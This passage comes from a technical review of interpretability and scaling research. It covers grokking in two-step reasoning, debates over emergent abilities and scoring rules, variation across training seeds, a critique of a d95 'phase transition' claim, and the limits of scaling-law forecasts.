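| Sign of generalisation | Near-perfect accuracy on unseen equations | Correct benchmark answers after fine-tuning | 80% accuracy on unexposed phrases |
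| Delay | Up to about a million steps | Differs between groups of data | Usually 100 to 900 steps |

Muckatira's comparison is closer to the original because both groups contain the same task. However, at no point had the models memorised the exposed group while still at chance on the other, and Muckatira and colleagues distinguish their short lag from the long gap in classical grokking. Over the same period, attention from the word that differs to the word it must agree with increased mainly in a few heads, and these heads differed between types of contrast. Number representations in Fu's 300-million-parameter transformer grew smoothly, which is further evidence that language models can acquire structure without a model-wide transition.

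### Grokked reasoning in two steps

Transformers trained on a closed set of facts do show grokking in the full sense. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that combine two facts, such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". To say when Barack's wife was born, the model must first identify Michelle internally and then look up her birth year.

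Researchers trained an 8-layer transformer with a width of 768 on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities, along with the answers to many two-step questions, each of which required combining two facts. Training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, when accuracy on new two-step questions was no higher than 9.2%. Accuracy on the new questions became nearly perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. The improvement was limited to facts that had appeared in other two-step questions during training. Even after 2 million steps, the model did not combine facts it had seen only on their own.

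Activation patching explained this result by showing that, in the grokked model, the first five layers retrieve Michelle and the upper layers retrieve her year of birth. Each set of layers needs its own copy of the facts it uses. Training doesn't push the upper layers to store a fact that never served as the second step, so they can't use it later. For a comparison task, such as judging which of two people is older, the model retrieves both facts in parallel in the lower layers. It needs only one copy of each, so it generalised even to facts it had seen only on their own.

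Before the model generalised, its middle layer already represented the intermediate entity, while the connection from that entity to the answer strengthened gradually. Wang and colleagues explain the change by the general circuit's efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for simpler tasks. With 7.2 two-step answers per individual fact, memorising everything means storing 8.2 items per fact, while the general circuit needs at most two copies of each fact. Raising the ratio to 18 let the model reach 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting the training set. Increasing the number of facts at the same ratio did not have this effect.

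Larger models needed fewer training steps but generalised in the same pattern. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models had often learned both facts but failed to combine them, and in which this gap did not shrink as the models grew. The circuit they describe may explain this, because adding parameters does not by itself put a second copy of a fact in the upper layers. Sharing weights between layers, which makes the same stored facts available at both steps, improved generalisation.

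In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this weight-sharing design to test whether the long training that grokking requires produces a better model. Their networks fitted the training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the intermediate entity began to appear in the middle layers on questions that combined facts seen only individually in training. The networks answered these questions reliably only after a million steps.

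When He and colleagues added training questions that used each of these facts in both positions, the networks followed the same path within 300,000 steps, without the long delay. The networks also did equally well when the researchers later taught them new facts. The researchers conclude that grokking connects more facts to a path the network has already formed for others, rather than creating a new way of reasoning.

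The delay also occurred without the path when the added questions used the facts only in the second position. Accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but the intermediate entity did not appear in the middle layers. These networks learned new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Even the networks with the path needed more training to use a new fact in the second step, although they could use it immediately in the first.

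He and colleagues identified the path by converting the middle layers' vectors into scores for possible entities. This method could miss an entity that a network represents in a form the conversion can't decode, so the networks without a visible path may still take two steps. The poor performance on new facts makes that possibility less likely. The findings apply only to transformers that share weights between layers, which standard language models don't do.

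## Abilities that appear only in larger models, and what can be forecast

Researchers can watch a circuit form during training by saving the network every few thousand steps. To study the effect of model size, however, they compare separately trained networks, usually one per size and often with a wide gap between neighbouring sizes. If a score is low in one model and high in the next size up, the larger model may have learned a new mechanism, but the jump can also come from the scoring rule or from luck in one training run.

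### Emergent abilities and the scoring objection

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results would therefore not predict it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did far better at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models showed the same rise at 68 billion.

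These sizes are now of historical interest. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that Meta's LLaMA-13B can outscore the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, because Meta trained it on more and better-filtered text. Chance-level scores in small models are also poor evidence that a larger one will fail. In another of Wei's examples, a test of word meaning called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

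In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that such jumps usually come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the other digits, it gets all n digits right with probability pⁿ. For ten-digit answers, this gives the following values.

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Accuracy on the whole answer |
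|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 |

Each row has one fewer wrong digit than the row above, yet accuracy on the whole answer stays near zero for three rows and then climbs steeply. A short test exaggerates the effect. On a 100-question test, a model in the first row has a 91% chance of scoring exactly zero, and a model in the second row has a 55% chance.

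Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the digits are not independent. A wrong carry can spoil several digits at once, so errors cluster and the share of fully correct answers is higher than pⁿ. In the extreme case, where a model gets either every digit right or every digit wrong, the per-digit and whole-answer scores are equal and the steep climb disappears.

The researchers tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with size when the answers had four or five digits. When they counted how many characters were wrong in the same outputs, performance improved steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance at getting whole answers right. But it is hard to determine the shape of a curve from four models, especially since the largest had 26 times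 as many parameters as the next largest.

The researchers also surveyed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent there appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the right option has the highest probability. LaMDA's apparent jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished when the researchers rescored those tasks using the squared error of the model's probabilities (the Brier score). The 92% figure is harder to interpret because it depends partly on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules.

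Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer was already falling in models whose accuracy was close to chance. They doubted that exact matching could explain every jump in accuracy, because classification tasks show jumps too. Schaeffer's account also covers those tasks, because choosing the most probable option involves a threshold. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 49% to 51%, its grade on that question goes from 0 to 1.

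Zhao describes the general case, in which a score that rises smoothly with model size becomes a step when a benchmark reports only whether the score exceeds a cut-off. This explains a step on one question, but the average over a multiple-choice test would still rise gradually if its questions crossed the cut-off at different sizes. A sharp rise in the average requires many questions to cross at about the same size, which the scoring rule alone does not explain.

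*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows continuous progress. The answer depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a correct ten-digit sum has little use for an answer with only nine correct digits, so the jump in usable answers is real, but it is not evidence that the model has started to add in a new way.

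### Thresholds in loss

To study emergence, Du and colleagues plotted task performance against loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested many checkpoints on 12 tasks. On eight of the tasks, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar exam test in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematics word problems. On these, all three models performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. This threshold is specific to the text and tokenizer used, so it doesn't carry over to other model families.

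The curve bends rather than jumps, but the result challenges the idea that a better scoring method always reveals earlier progress. On the two exam tests, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option. This continuous measure, too, began to improve only below the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues note that such an improvement does not always mean that a model has got better at the task.

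For example, on a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on an option picked at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Both give the right option an average probability of 25%, so the second scores better only because it is less confident.

These continuous measures covered only the exam tests. The mathematics problems require an exact match with the final answer, so Schaeffer's objection still applies to them. The threshold on exams could also reflect the answer format, since Lieberum's 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model had learned some answers but could not convert them into letters. But scores on Du's reading-comprehension test, which has a similar format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the exam questions are simply harder.

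### Differences between training runs

Most scaling curves show a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers per size that differed only in their random seed. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed.

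Suppose successful runs score 80% and failed runs score 0%, and that 30%, 45%, 55% and 70% of runs succeed at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 24% to 36%, 44% and 56%. The most common score jumps from 0% to 80% between the second and third sizes, and a researcher with one run per size will probably see a jump somewhere. The addition experiment showed roughly this pattern. The average over seeds rose fairly smoothly, while the most common score and the curves for some individual seeds jumped.

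The task also required a minimum model size. Runs first succeeded at three layers when width was fixed, and at two heads per layer when depth was fixed. Most runs at these sizes still failed, so a researcher who relied on single runs would overestimate the size needed to learn the task. The split between successful and failed runs remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, so it was not an artefact of exact matching.

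Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for Qwen2.5 they used a substitute. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different seeds per mixture. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it did not produce valid options at all, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all performed around that level or above it. (Venkatesh's claim of a phase transition between the same two sizes rests on one model of each.)

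All the runs at one size inherited most of their weights from the same pretrained model, so they may not vary as independently trained models would. The split also mainly concerns answer format. Still, it shows that comparing one small model with one larger model can make a difference in the probability of success look like a threshold.

### What would show a change in mechanism

A score can jump while the mechanism stays the same. For example, a model that kept using one addition procedure but made fewer and fewer errors would produce every row of the table of ten-digit answers. The clock and pizza networks both reach perfect accuracy, so if they count as different algorithms, the mechanism can also change without a jump in the score.

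The clearest cases in which size makes a new mechanism possible involve depth. An ordinary transformer with one layer can't form an induction head, however wide it is. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty, and presents this as a strong argument against Schaeffer. The result shows that some abilities require a minimum depth, but not that this caused the jumps in GPT-3 or LaMDA. Depth could explain those jumps only if the tasks needed more layers than the smaller models had.

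Test sentences can sometimes reveal which rule a network follows. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that all fit two different rules. One rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The other depends on word order, for instance by moving the first auxiliary. For "The dog that can bark does run", the first rule gives "Does the dog that can bark run?" and the second gives "Can the dog that bark does run?"

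Networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had learned the other rule. The larger networks therefore followed one rule more consistently, and the random seed influenced which rule they learned. This is better evidence that the algorithm changed than a rising score on ordinary questions would be, although it doesn't identify the circuits.

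For a language model, a convincing test would begin by training models from several seeds at each of several closely spaced sizes on both sides of the jump. Researchers would trace the circuit in the larger models and check that disabling a supposedly new step lowers the score to the smaller models' level. They would then use the same method to look for that step in the smaller models. If the step were missing, supplying its result by activation patching should let a smaller model finish the task, provided it already had the later steps. If the smaller models had every step but carried some out unreliably, size would have improved an existing mechanism.

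Zhao similarly considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds up under changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of data, and under a check of the mechanism. Wei, Schaeffer, Du and their colleagues measured only models' outputs, so their dispute can't settle whether the internal algorithm changed.

### A claimed phase transition in legal reasoning

Measurements of internal vectors can be just as ambiguous. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-70B on law, mathematics, science and programming. Its main measure, d95, is the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a set of internal vectors. For law, d95 fell by 45%, from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger, while for mathematics it was 501 in both. Anderson describes the drop for law as a phase transition in which legal reasoning "crystallizes"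 into a simpler structure.

Anderson calculated d95 at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The legal prompts asked for the subject area of US Supreme Court opinions. The fall in d95 therefore reflects how the models represent opinions before classifying them, and is weak evidence about how they work through the steps of a legal argument. The models also come from different releases, so size is not the only difference between them.

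The numbers are another reason for doubt. Anderson also calculated a local d95 from the vectors along each response, and reported the ratio of the global value to the local one. The last column below shows the local value, calculated by dividing the global value by that ratio.

| Domain | Prompts | Global d95, 8B and 70B | Ratio, 8B and 70B | Local d95, 8B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 5,000 | 501 and 274 | 9.82 and 0.98 | 51 and 280 |
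| Mathematics | 7,473 | 501 and 501 | 9.82 and 9.82 | 51 and 51 |
| Science | 500 | 237 and 235 | 4.65 and 1.03 | 51 and 228 |
| Programming | 164 | 115 and 92 | 1.12 and 1.10 | 103 and 84 |

The value 501 occurs three times and 51 occurs four times. The program that produced them may have calculated only 500 or 50 directions and returned the next whole number whenever those directions captured less than 95% of the variation. If so, the true values for mathematics could be anything above 500 in both models, so they would not show that its geometry stayed the same. The fall for law could also be larger than 45%.

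Anderson interprets the fall in the ratio for law, from 9.82 to 0.98, as a sign that the larger model has untangled its representations. (One passage gives the smaller model's ratio as about 1.1.) The ratio falls mostly because the local value rises more than fivefold, while the global value falls by less than half. If a limit of 50 directions kept the local value low only in the smaller model, the untangling could be largely an artefact.

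The number of prompts matters too, because 164 vectors can vary in at most 163 directions. In the smaller model, domains with more prompts have a higher d95, apart from the tie at 501. Anderson acknowledges that differences between the datasets may explain part of the contrast between domains.

One pattern did not change with model size. In both models and all four domains, successive steps from one token's vector to the next pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.4. Anderson calls this a universal feature of transformer reasoning, but one would expect a similar value without any reasoning. Vectors drawn independently from one distribution would give about −0.5, because each vector is the end of one step and the start of the next.

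Anderson concedes that two model sizes are too few to tell a sharp transition from smooth compression, and that the evidence is correlational and comes from a single model family. Even a well-measured transition in d95 would be a change in geometry, which isn't enough to show that the larger model uses a new algorithm.

### Three premises of a forecast

To predict from small models that a larger one will have a particular ability, and will produce it in a known way, a forecaster must assume that the trend in loss will continue to the larger model, that performance on the task will follow loss, and that the mechanisms found in small models will persist.

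The first premise has the best support, though extrapolation requires care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a Chinchilla-style scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They could not fit a reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size. They got a clear but imprecise law with 64 combinations and an accurate one with 256.

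Small models need this much tuning because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Even with good tuning, extending the fit to much larger models magnifies small errors in it. The largest test model had only eight times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit.

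The second premise contains two claims: that models with the same loss perform equally well, and that the curve relating performance to loss continues predictably beyond the models already tested.

Du's experiments support the claim about equal loss. For each of the 12 tasks, the results of all three models fell on nearly the same curve, as did those of 28 other models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters. Published results for LLaMA agreed, except that the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss early in training. The 2026 study by Lourie and colleagues relies on the same correspondence and cites evidence that it holds across architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the training data stay the same.

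Loss does not always predict results on tasks, however. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5, the training losses of the 80 runs formed one smooth group, but their MMLU results formed separate clusters. Changes in the data matter too. In Hernandez's models, repeated text damaged copying far more than the test loss suggested. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) studied models of up to about 200 million parameters that read chemical notation. Their loss improved with size as expected, but in some settings it failed to predict results on tasks.

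The claim that the curve can be extended fails more often. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. They looked for a straight-line relationship between task performance and a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, and found a close fit for only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much or improved suddenly.

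The choice of text for measuring loss also affected the conclusions. On one question-answering task, models trained on RedPajama seemed to improve sooner than models trained on C4, another collection of web text, when researchers measured loss on C4. The order reversed when they measured it on computer code. Details of the test could matter as much. Performance on a set of common-sense questions changed direction in one study but improved cleanly in another, where the questions had more answer options.

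The 39% measures how often one simple method worked on one set of tasks, and these researchers acknowledge that better methods could improve on it. It is also consistent with Du's results, because a task can depend on loss in the same way at every model size and still be impossible to forecast from weak models. For example, a forecaster who had only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen flat MMLU scores and no sign of the loss at which they would start to rise.

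Recent work tries to get around this by using more information than average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a network to predict future accuracy from the losses on individual tokens and the model's earlier accuracies. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) forecasts the best performance attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than average performance, partly because training after pretraining can change task results considerably. The proxy-metrics study covers graduate-level science and competitive programming, and reports that nobody had tested the earlier task-level laws on these.

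### What follows when only the loss is predictable

If only the first premise holds, a forecaster can predict the average loss of a larger model trained in the same way on the same kind of text. This is enough to choose a model size for a given budget, or to judge which of two designs will predict text better. The forecaster still cannot predict the score on a particular task or the size at which an ability will appear, and cannot rule out an ability because small models lack it. A smooth loss curve also does not mean that abilities will improve smoothly, since a rare task barely affects the average.

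If models with equal loss also perform equally well, a small model trained for a long time can show what a larger one will do when it reaches the same loss. This helps with planning, but only for losses that small models can reach. It cannot reveal abilities that require a lower loss than any existing model has achieved.

For tasks on which training runs split into successes and failures, Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the probability that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. If 40% of runs succeed and score 80%, and the rest score 0%, the expected score is 32%, but hardly any run would score that. A developer who plans to train one large model needs to know about both outcomes.

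If the third premise holds, a forecaster could predict how the larger model reaches its answers, and so which inputs are likely to cause errors. Some evidence supports the premise for tasks that small models can already do, such as picking the right name in the Pythia models. But if small models lack an ability, they may have no complete circuit to extrapolate from. A forecast of the loss can't show which circuit the larger model will use, because networks with very different circuits can have almost the same loss, as Kaplan's 6-layer and 48-layer networks did.
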